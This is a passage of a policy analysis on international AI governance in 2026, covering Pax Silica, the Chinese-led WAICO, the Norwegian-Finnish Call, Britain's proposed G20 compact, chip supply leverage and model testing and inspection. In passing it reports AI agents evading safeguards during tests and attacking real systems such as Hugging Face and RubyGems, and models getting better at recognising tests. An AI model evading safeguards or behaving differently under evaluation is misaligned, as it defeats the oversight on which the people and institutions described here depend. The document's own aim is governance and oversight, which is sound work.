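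It also has a reason not to use it. If all three restrain themselves, each gets 9 − 4 = 5, whereas a member that left would bring down the treaty and end up with nothing. Three parties can therefore sustain an agreement, although each now has two rivals to inspect. But governments that had just spent hundreds of billions to catch up would lose more by stopping short of the frontier. If they lost 10 through restraint, the treaty would leave them with −1 and they would refuse it without compensation. China already resists limits that would freeze the American lead, and a European project would bring a second party with the same complaint into the negotiations.

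A weaker model could do more for safety than a frontier one. By the leverage formula in section 2, a government can credibly threaten to shut out an American company only if local users have a decent alternative, and a model some months behind the leaders would be enough. The European Commission could then suspend an unsafe American model without leaving hospitals and companies with no substitute, and the United States and China would not need the weaker model's developer to sign a treaty. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, asked the G7 for something close to this when he urged democracies to produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. The weaker model would not replace Mythos 5 for defenders facing attackers with equally strong tools, so governments would still want access to the best American models for some purposes.

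Middle powers could also offer not to build a frontier model. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in exchange for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of talks on disarmament. In an AI equivalent, middle powers would give up the shared project in exchange for guaranteed access to American and Chinese models and independent tests of them. The United States and China would agree to this only if they thought the project likely to succeed, so its sponsors might have to spend a good part of the money before they could bargain with it. They would also have to ask for the tests. In June they asked for access, which Washington could have granted without changing how anyone develops AI.

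## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization: two rival groupings

On 25 June 2026, while foreign customers still had no access to Anthropic's newest models, the US State Department held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica. Nine more parties joined, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Three weeks later, China brought representatives of 29 countries to Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Pax Silica is a set of declarations about securing chips, minerals, factories and ports, while WAICO is a treaty organisation that offers training and shared technology, mainly to developing countries.

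### How each group recruited its members

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official leading the initiative, told the Hudson Institute that Qatar and the UAE had just joined and that India would follow in February. Helberg wanted partners with "unique capabilities", so the United States was choosing countries for what they could supply.

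By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories to Pax Silica. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, gives the same total, 24 countries and the EU, but also includes Taiwan, which other lists treat as a guest. Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centres on the United States, and omits Canada and Mexico.

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026), almost five months before Pax Silica, so the proposal cannot have been a reply to it. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their signatures on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

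By November China counted 38 founding members and had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, gave the approval. China's foreign ministry invited more countries to join, but WAICO has no known G7 member.

### Obligations and benefits

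Pax Silica creates no legal duties. Its most detailed text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The State Department's release, as summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, counted nine.

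The ten governments agreed to protect two kinds of asset. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power networks and digital platforms. Each government should enforce its own protective policies more strongly, and five proposed working groups would deal with:

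- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

The declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls against China, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). ifeng also reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to make its own.

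Pax Silica members hope for investment and easier trade. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals and manufacturing. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify cargo with cryptography and speed trusted shipments through customs, starting in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the official listing gave total funding as $0. As of mid-November, the article could not establish how much of either sum the government had spent.

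Hosting a Pax Silica hub can also be unpopular. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

WAICO has the firmer legal form, because states that ratify its agreement take on obligations under international law. China has published little about those obligations. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental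 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The World AI Cooperation Organization offers mostly training and technology. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the 2025 proposal as an offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The priorities had changed little by the time China ratified. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) summarised a briefing at which foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised practical cooperation and help for developing countries to build capacity. These countries want much the same things as India and Brazil, and Washington had offered them little beyond the chance to buy American products.

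In October 2026 the United States made an offer closer to WAICO's with the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a declaration that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promoted at a science forum in Japan. The governments that endorsed it promised to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing power, experiment with new ways of funding science, and support young scientists. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists 17 countries. Seven are European (Britain, Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus), and the others are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, the UAE, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile. India is not on the list. Indonesia and Kazakhstan had signed the WAICO agreement in July.

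### Frontier safety in the two groups' texts

In Pax Silica's documents, security mostly means keeping technology away from rivals. The San Francisco Declaration's working group on security and resilience could help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but neither the State Department's account of the declaration nor the White House's account of the Kyoto Vision mentions tests of what a model can do.

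Another Pax Silica text could make a safety agreement harder to reach. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a statement on AI policy that ITIF describes as a commitment to expand access to AI and encourage its development. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories commit to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The statement cannot oblige a government to repeal a law, and a country can join Pax Silica without signing it. But American officials could quote it if a signatory later proposes mandatory tests.

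European governments have pursued safety elsewhere. Five days before the San Francisco signing, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories treat the risks of frontier models as global and agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. The Netherlands thus had separate texts for supply chains and safety, with no published link between them.

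WAICO at least has safety among its aims. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, its members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. This wording covers problems as different as biased hiring software and the loss of control over an AI agent, and China's summaries of the agreement mention no capability threshold, test or duty to report incidents.

WAICO could probably draft standards. China raised the idea in 2025, and international standards are often voluntary until a government writes them into its laws or purchasing rules. Members that receive Chinese models and training might adopt a WAICO standard along with them. But there is no sign that WAICO can enforce anything. The published accounts describe no inspectors or penalties, and the organisation was not yet fully operating in November. It has no authority over American developers, because the United States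 is not a member. To check Chinese developers, it would need Beijing to admit its inspectors, and China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify it.

Many of its members are likely to rely on Chinese open-weight models, which have had weaker safeguards than American ones. They could begin with a smaller request, that Chinese companies share safety test results before publishing a model, since nobody can recall it afterwards. This would protect the members and would not need American consent. None of them has publicly asked for it.

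### Chipmaking inputs from four suppliers

Unlike WAICO, Pax Silica is connected to every economy that an advanced AI chip depends on. To make one, a factory coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, prints a layer of circuits on it, and repeats the process dozens of times. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of very fast memory.

Japanese companies make most of the best photoresists, the machines that apply them and about half of the world's silicon discs. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's leading chips, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory, and the American company Micron is the main alternative supplier.

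A factory without photoresist cannot make up for it with extra memory, so one supplier could hold up the whole industry. Closing a market, by contrast, works best when many countries do it together.

Some embargoes would do damage faster than others. If ASML stopped selling new machines, installed machines would keep working as long as spare parts and service engineers were available. Photoresist spoils within months, so factories cannot store much of it. Every new AI chip needs memory, so a Korean embargo would soon reduce shipments.

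Governments have used such inputs as leverage, though for other purposes. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korean companies found other suppliers and made more at home, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the limits within days.

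The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment after American pressure. These measures slow China's progress in AI, but they impose no requirements on the American companies that lead the field. No supplier has publicly demanded safety tests or limits on training in return for its products.

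One reason is that all four depend on the United States for much more than AI. American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea, Taiwan needs American weapons, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. By section 2's formula, an embargo could do the United States great harm and still give the supplier negative leverage, because the supplier might lose American protection. Companies in all four are also earning record sums from the AI boom. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe's lack of a common industrial policy for semiconductors weakens its position, and that the United States treats a divided Europe as easier to manage.

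Asking the three memory companies for their sales figures would be safer than an embargo. Suppose each AI chip contains eight stacks of memory, and the companies report selling 40 million stacks in a year. The world could not have gained more than 5 million such chips that year, whatever their buyers declare. Parties to a compute limit could compare this total with the number of chips counted in known data centres, and a large gap would suggest a hidden data centre.

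The method would work less well for China, because American rules have barred Korean companies from selling it their best memory since December 2024, and Chinese companies are developing their own. Beijing would have to publish comparable figures, and might refuse. But the suppliers could start with their own sales, and Pax Silica's working group on supply chains would be an obvious place to propose this. The Silicon Highway, a system that verifies chip shipments to stop smuggling, could also help inspectors count chips if members agreed to share the records.

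### Who has signed what

The table covers twelve countries. A dash means no known signature.

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Kyoto Vision | WAICO | The Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Brazil | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| India | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Indonesia | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
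| Norway | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| South Africa | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Membership of either group is a poor guide to a country's position on frontier safety. Six of the twelve countries signed the Call, which asks for human control of AI and mandatory testing. Five of those six belong to Pax Silica and two to WAICO, with Kazakhstan in both. India and Japan joined Pax Silica, and Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO, without signing the Call. Saudi Arabia's main link to the American side is its chip deals, which did not require it to join any group.

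Qatar is the most surprising entry in the table. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) lists it as a signatory of the WAICO agreement. Four months after the WAICO signing, Qatar was one of the ten governments that signed in San Francisco. If the list is right, Washington did not treat WAICO membership as a reason to keep a country out of its inner circle.

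### Kazakhstan signs with everyone

Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China, mines about two fifths of the world's uranium and wants to become the AI centre of Central Asia. Jewish Insider reported that Kazakhstan would join Pax Silica in the week of the Washington summit in June 2026. On 16 July, during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's official visit to China, it signed the WAICO agreement. It signed the Call on 21 September and endorsed the Kyoto Vision about two weeks later.

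Signing Pax Silica and the Kyoto Vision keeps Kazakhstan close to the United States, which controls advanced chips. Kazakhstan needs that relationship because its first large supercomputer, opened in 2025, runs on Nvidia processors. The country also plans a "Data Center Valley" of up to 1 gigawatt.

WAICO offers Kazakhstan a larger role than it could expect in an American-led group. Kazakhstan has proposed to host a regional office and to hold the organisation's first meeting in Astana, the capital. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister for AI, told The Astana Times that countries now compete for talent, computing power and data as well as for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". Signing the Call required little of Kazakhstan because it has no frontier developer to restrain.

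Hedging was easy because none of these texts requires a member to reject the others. The American chip rule of November 2026 is stricter, and it would apply to the Data Center Valley if the site used American chips. It is therefore easier for Kazakhstan to belong to both groups than to serve customers from both in one data centre.

Kazakhstan also has unusually good credentials as a go-between. In the 1990s it gave up the roughly 1,400 nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its soil. Since 2019 it has hosted an International Atomic Energy Agency reserve of low-enriched uranium, which countries can buy from if their usual supply fails. With this record, it could plausibly offer a site where American and Chinese experts test models together, or an archive for reports on AI incidents.

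Kazakhstan has not publicly offered either. Tokayev has called for more international cooperation on the dangers of AI, but Kazakhstan's known proposals for WAICO are about meetings and offices. A first session in Astana would be a good time to propose that members report serious incidents, and the Call's other signatories could then adopt the same practice. Until Kazakhstan makes a proposal of this kind, its behaviour fits Tran's strategy of hedging better than it fits mediation.

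### Whether the groups divide AI governance

The title of Brookings' July briefing guide, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), expresses the pessimistic view. Chinese officials and newspapers take a similar view of Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses Pax Silica's members of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. This is partly fair, since the group is meant to reduce dependence on China, which could hardly join. The criticism is also convenient for Beijing, whose own organisation is open to everyone but has its headquarters in Shanghai.

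The argument that the two groupings deepen division has practical grounds. Small foreign ministries that staff working groups for Washington and training programmes for Beijing will have fewer people left for safety talks. The groups could also produce incompatible standards. If WAICO adopted one test for a dangerous model and Pax Silica's members another, a developer could choose the easier test, and negotiators would have to reconcile the two before they could write a common rule.

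The optimistic view is that countries in both groups can pass ideas between them. Kazakhstan and apparently Qatar belong to both, Indonesia has signed texts on each side, and the Call has attracted members of both. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly punished a country for these overlapping ties. Despite the rivalry, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen four days after the San Francisco signing.

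The groups are not closed blocs, as the optimists say, but countries that belong to both can achieve little without a proposal to take from one to the other. The fifth test in section 2 requires either the same wording in both sides' documents or a test result that both accept, and the published texts contain neither. The groups are not divided over rules for frontier models either, because neither has written any.

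On the first test, neither leader negotiates safety terms for its members. The June statement, which favours growth over strict regulation, is the closest either has come to enlisting members against limits. The UAE, Singapore, Norway and Kazakhstan, all members of Pax Silica, still signed the Call three months later.

The second test gives the clearest result, since neither group is known to make safety a condition of entry. Washington could add this condition more easily than Beijing because its partners want chips that only American companies can supply. China has less to withhold as long as its best-known models are free to download. The four chipmaking suppliers could press Washington for such a condition from inside Pax Silica, which would be less risky for them than an embargo, but they have not yet tried.

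## The Norwegian-Finnish call and Britain's planned G20 compact

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has written rules for frontier models, so governments that want such rules have had to ask for them elsewhere. On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched the Call, a one-page statement about frontier AI alone. Britain did not sign it, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20, which includes the United States and China, will agree to similar principles at a summit in November 2027.

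### Three requests

The text, published on the Finnish president's website, refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. The signatories then make separate requests of companies, governments and UN members.

The signatories called on companies to write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They did not say who would make the tests mandatory, and none of them promised a law. A protocol that a company writes for itself binds only its own staff. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", which is stronger than the wording they signed.

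An evaluator's access largely determines what a test can show. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product tests the model and its filters together. If a filter blocks a question about making a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the filter works, but not whether the model could give the answer to a criminal who gets round the filter. A fuller test needs a version with the filters off, a record of the model's reasoning, and enough computing time for the model to work on a hard task for hours. Companies are understandably reluctant to share the unfiltered version because it is the most dangerous one they have. The Call asks for "sufficient access" but leaves the definition of "sufficient" for later.

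A check before release would also have missed the summer's escapes, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Those incidents fit better with the request for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The signatories could start on this without the United States or China. The European Commission, whose president signed the Call, already receives incident reports under the AI Act. It could agree to pass summaries to the other signatories, although its duty to protect companies' secrets would limit what it shared. The Call does not name an office to receive reports or define a serious incident. A pool of reports would also have the same gaps as Europe's reports, such as the attack on RubyGems, which OpenAI did not formally report.

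The Call's most ambitious and most tentative request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The idea of convening states is the newest of these, and it would take several steps to work. States would first have to agree on a threshold, such as a model's ability to do most of the work of building its successor. Someone would then have to measure new models against it, and the developer or its government would have to report the result. Only then could the institution call a meeting, and the Call does not oblige states to do anything at that meeting.

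Such meetings could still be useful. American and Chinese officials would hear the same evidence at the same time, and countries without a frontier developer would have a regular chance to ask what the developers' governments intended to do. But the Call is a non-binding statement by leaders. It has no deadlines or penalties, and no parliament has to ratify it.

### Who signed

Reports differ on how many countries signed. Aguirre counted 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the European Commission. The first list of signatories has 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and the Commission's president, so it covers 20 countries and the Commission. Leaders of other countries could still sign.

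Eight of the 20 countries are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the UAE, Kenya and South Africa. The group is broader than the usual list of rich democracies. It includes two Gulf monarchies that depend on American chips and two members of WAICO, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

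The list also includes signatories with each useful kind of leverage. The UAE hosts data centres for American developers, the Netherlands has ASML, and the Commission can restrict a model in a large market. None of the three tied its leverage to the Call, and signing did not commit anyone to use theirs. That probably helps to explain why such different governments could agree.

The countries that did not sign matter more for an agreement, and they include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Of the 19 countries in the G20, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were on the first list, along with the president of the European Commission. France's absence is the hardest to explain, because President Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI at the UN the next day. Britain may have stayed off the list to preserve its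 chances of acting as a mediator. Burnham was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time as prime minister, and Trump rejected any international scheme for AI that week.

### The UN in September 2026

Norway and Finland timed their launch for the opening of the UN General Assembly. On the same day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The General Assembly had created this panel of 40 experts in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States and Paraguay. Secretary-General António Guterres then asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Two days after the launch, the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council.

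The General Assembly's 2025 resolution also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. The Dialogue is open to every UN member and is one of the mechanisms a new institution could build on. But the panel assesses evidence and may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue produces summaries written by its chairs. Neither can address military AI, inspect a laboratory or require a company to hand over a model.

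Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but argued that the situation required practical solutions. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt the most dangerous lines of work, and shut out companies that failed basic safety requirements. He also wanted countries to hold companies liable for serious harm and their executives criminally liable. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

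Most signatories could not do all of this. A country with no frontier developer has nothing to license before development and no dangerous research to halt. It can meet Aguirre's last demand by closing its market, but a small country would gain little by doing so alone. The EU is the exception among the signatories, but by early December it had not used its power to exclude a model, so Aguirre's complaint is fair to that extent.

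### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal came ten weeks later. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He brought a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's testing body for frontier AI, had sent him the day before. The letter, quoted in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), reported evidence that AI companies were speeding up their work by using AI to build their next models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but judged that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) added that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

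The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for the Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might be embedded in the laboratories. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) noted that no other government had yet agreed to any of this.

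| Subject | The Call | The Compact as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Developers report incidents quickly |
| International body | UN members explore creating one | None in the four guardrails |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when AI crosses one | None in the four guardrails |
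| Other countries | Access to expertise and evaluation in every region | Britain offers its institute's expertise |

The Compact is softer than the Call on the points Washington is most likely to refuse. It would create no new institution, and its checks would cover how a company manages risk, which could mean reviewing documents as well as testing a model. Its main advantage is that Britain will present it directly to the United States and China.

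Burnham justified the Compact by the danger of AI that improves itself, but none of his guardrails forbids a company to automate its research. The closest is the principle that people must be able to step in. A company could accept that principle and still let AI systems do nearly all the design work on the next model, if it could show a way to stop them. The institute says nobody can yet prove that such a method would work on a more capable system. An embedded expert could at least report how much of the research people still supervised, and this may be the most valuable detail in the plan.

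The guardrail against bad actors could cause disputes with other G20 members. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Developers cannot choose who uses an open-weight model, so China, whose best-known models are open-weight, could see this as an attack on its companies. Countries that keep Chinese models in case America cuts off access again might agree with China. Brazil and Indonesia, which are G20 members and signed the WAICO agreement, are obvious candidates. Britain could avoid this dispute by limiting the guardrail to models that exceed an agreed danger threshold, but the Compact has no such threshold.

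### Eleven months

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in mid-December, where Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Officials would then negotiate through 2027 and present a text to leaders that November. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards before then.

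He had reason to. If the computing power used to train the largest models keeps growing fourfold a year, the biggest training runs in November 2027 will use about three and a half times as much as those of December 2026. Any standard that describes today's models in detail would need revision before anyone signed it. Standards for how to test models, who gets access and when to report would go out of date more slowly.

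The G20 is in poor shape. It has no permanent secretariat and works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Rogers (2026), in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, notes that the Trump administration boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, prefers deals that run through Washington, and uses tariffs when other countries refuse its demands. Trump also said he would not invite South Africa, one of the five G20 countries on the Call's first list, to Miami. Rogers' suggestion to start with the Commonwealth has some appeal for AI, because Australia, Canada, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore have all signed the Call. India is the most important Commonwealth country that has not signed, and its support would matter more than another European signature.

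The plan's model is the Financial Stability Board, which Gordon Brown and the other G20 leaders set up at the London summit of April 2009, during the financial crisis and Britain's last presidency. The board coordinates rules for banks and other financial firms. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members agree on standards and review one another's progress. The standards bind banks once members write them into their own laws. An AI compact could work the same way. Leaders would endorse testing and reporting standards, each government would apply them to the developers under its control, and the other governments would check that it had done so.

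The comparison has two problems. The 2009 crisis had already cost every member a great deal, whereas AI incidents have so far hurt a few organisations at a time. The United States also wanted common bank rules in 2009, because it did not want its own banks to face stricter rules than their rivals, but it does not want common rules for AI now. Even in banking, at the start of 2026 the United States had still not fully applied the last part of the rules, which regulators agreed in 2017. A compact of this kind would let the American government decide how strict AI rules in America should be.

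*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos's early December summary of a Politico article, listed obstacles: American reservations, China's ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within Burnham's own government. Burnham had admitted that he at first needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet, and called it "unthinkable" how much more important the issue had become in his four months in office. Some of his better-informed colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails, but only if it wins the support of the United States and China.

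### An honest broker with an ally

Burnham claims that Britain is well placed to do that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September his argument that Britain's ties with the EU, the US and China, and its institute's expertise, could make it an "honest broker". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, also credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both leading countries, but finds it in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

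The claim is partly right. Britain persuaded China to attend the Bletchley summit in 2023 and sign its declaration, despite doubts among some British politicians. American developers have given the institute early access to their models, which few other foreign bodies have had. Burnham also took care to describe his principles as guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", and promised Trump a measured approach. Trump had called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX", so this was probably the most Burnham could offer without dropping the subject.

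Beijing has less reason to see Britain as neutral. Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica, and the speech in which Burnham took his G20 plan to the UN also covered a British-American partnership on AI for defence, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). A mediator does not have to be neutral, and influence over the stronger party can make one more useful. But China would have to believe that Britain would report a dangerous American model as readily as a Chinese one, even though Britain's defence relies on American intelligence and equipment.

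It would help if Britain shared the chair with Singapore, which has signed the Call and deals comfortably with both capitals. A Chinese delegation would find it easier to accept a standard that Singaporean and British officials had drafted together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a growing sense among other middle powers that they need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help them do so. Britain had made a start in April. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) named France, Germany and Canada as partners, all of them American allies.

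### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Asked about an AI bill, Burnham said that common international principles should come before national legislation. This is a change from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The government has set no timetable for a bill. In September parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law, and in November the government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators.

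Britain has a case for waiting to legislate. A law that differed from later international standards would soon need rewriting, and companies dislike having to meet several versions of the same test. Washington has also shown that it will retaliate against foreign technology rules. In December 2025 it paused a technology agreement with Britain over trade disputes that included Britain's tax on digital services. If Britain wants Trump to accept principles in 2027, it may not want to begin the year in a dispute with Washington over a bill.

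The case for legislating first is stronger. The institute tests models with the companies' permission, which they can withdraw. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told Burnham at the committee that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. That may be true, but those people cannot bind their companies' future managers.

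A modest law need not provoke much opposition either. If Britain required only the documents that developers already prepare under the EU's Code of Practice, the law would add little to their costs and give Britain something to show other G20 members. As it is, Burnham will be asking China, India and Brazil to agree to independent checks that no British law requires, and if the summit fails, Britain will still have no law of its own.

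### Tests that both leaders might accept

Besides providing a meeting place, Britain could become the kind of trusted tester that Tran's theory of brokerage describes. Its AI Security Institute has already tested models from both countries on cyberattack tasks. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

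By this estimate, if Washington persuaded its companies to hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills, an open-weight model with similar skills might appear within about half a year. The pause would give defenders that long to repair their software. A longer delay would require Chinese developers to hold back as well. American officials could have made the same estimate, but Beijing would suspect them of exaggerating, and Washington would suspect Chinese officials of the same.

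The institute needs a company's permission to test its closed models, and Washington can override that permission, as its June order showed. Anyone can test open-weight models without asking their makers, but if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the institute would need Beijing's permission too.

Testers also have to agree on methods. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya. It started by testing the same model in several countries and found that small differences in method could change the results. Scores from London and Shanghai are therefore comparable only if both teams give the model the same tools, time and number of attempts. China is not a member of the network, though it launched a domestic counterpart in February 2025. A first joint exercise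 could use an old open-weight model, which would put no secrets at risk.

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, whoever runs them. One successful attack proves that the model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find an attack is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, particularly when models have become better at recognising tests. An agreement that let a developer release any model that passed would rely on this weaker evidence.

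### Neutral inspectors

Limits on training would need inspectors as well as testers. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to work without learning a company's secrets. AI chips would store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, and the company would have to produce a training record that accounts for each snapshot. The inspectors would then rerun short stretches of the recorded training on a computer that both sides trusted.

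The sample can be small. If a company hides a forbidden run on 5 per cent of its chips, each chip the inspectors pick has a 95 per cent chance of showing no sign of it. The chance that n chips all show no sign is about 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 59 chips. If the company uses only 1 per cent of its chips, the inspectors need to check 299. These numbers hardly change whether the site has 20,000 chips or a million. But the company must give the inspectors a complete list of its chips, and a secret data centre would not be on it. Today's chips also do not keep such snapshots, so Nvidia and its Chinese rivals would have to add the function.

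A third country could house the trusted computer and supply the inspectors. It would hold fragments of the world's most valuable models, and both powers' spies would try to get them. That favours hosts with strong cyber-defences, such as Singapore, over hosts with the best diplomatic credentials, such as Kazakhstan.

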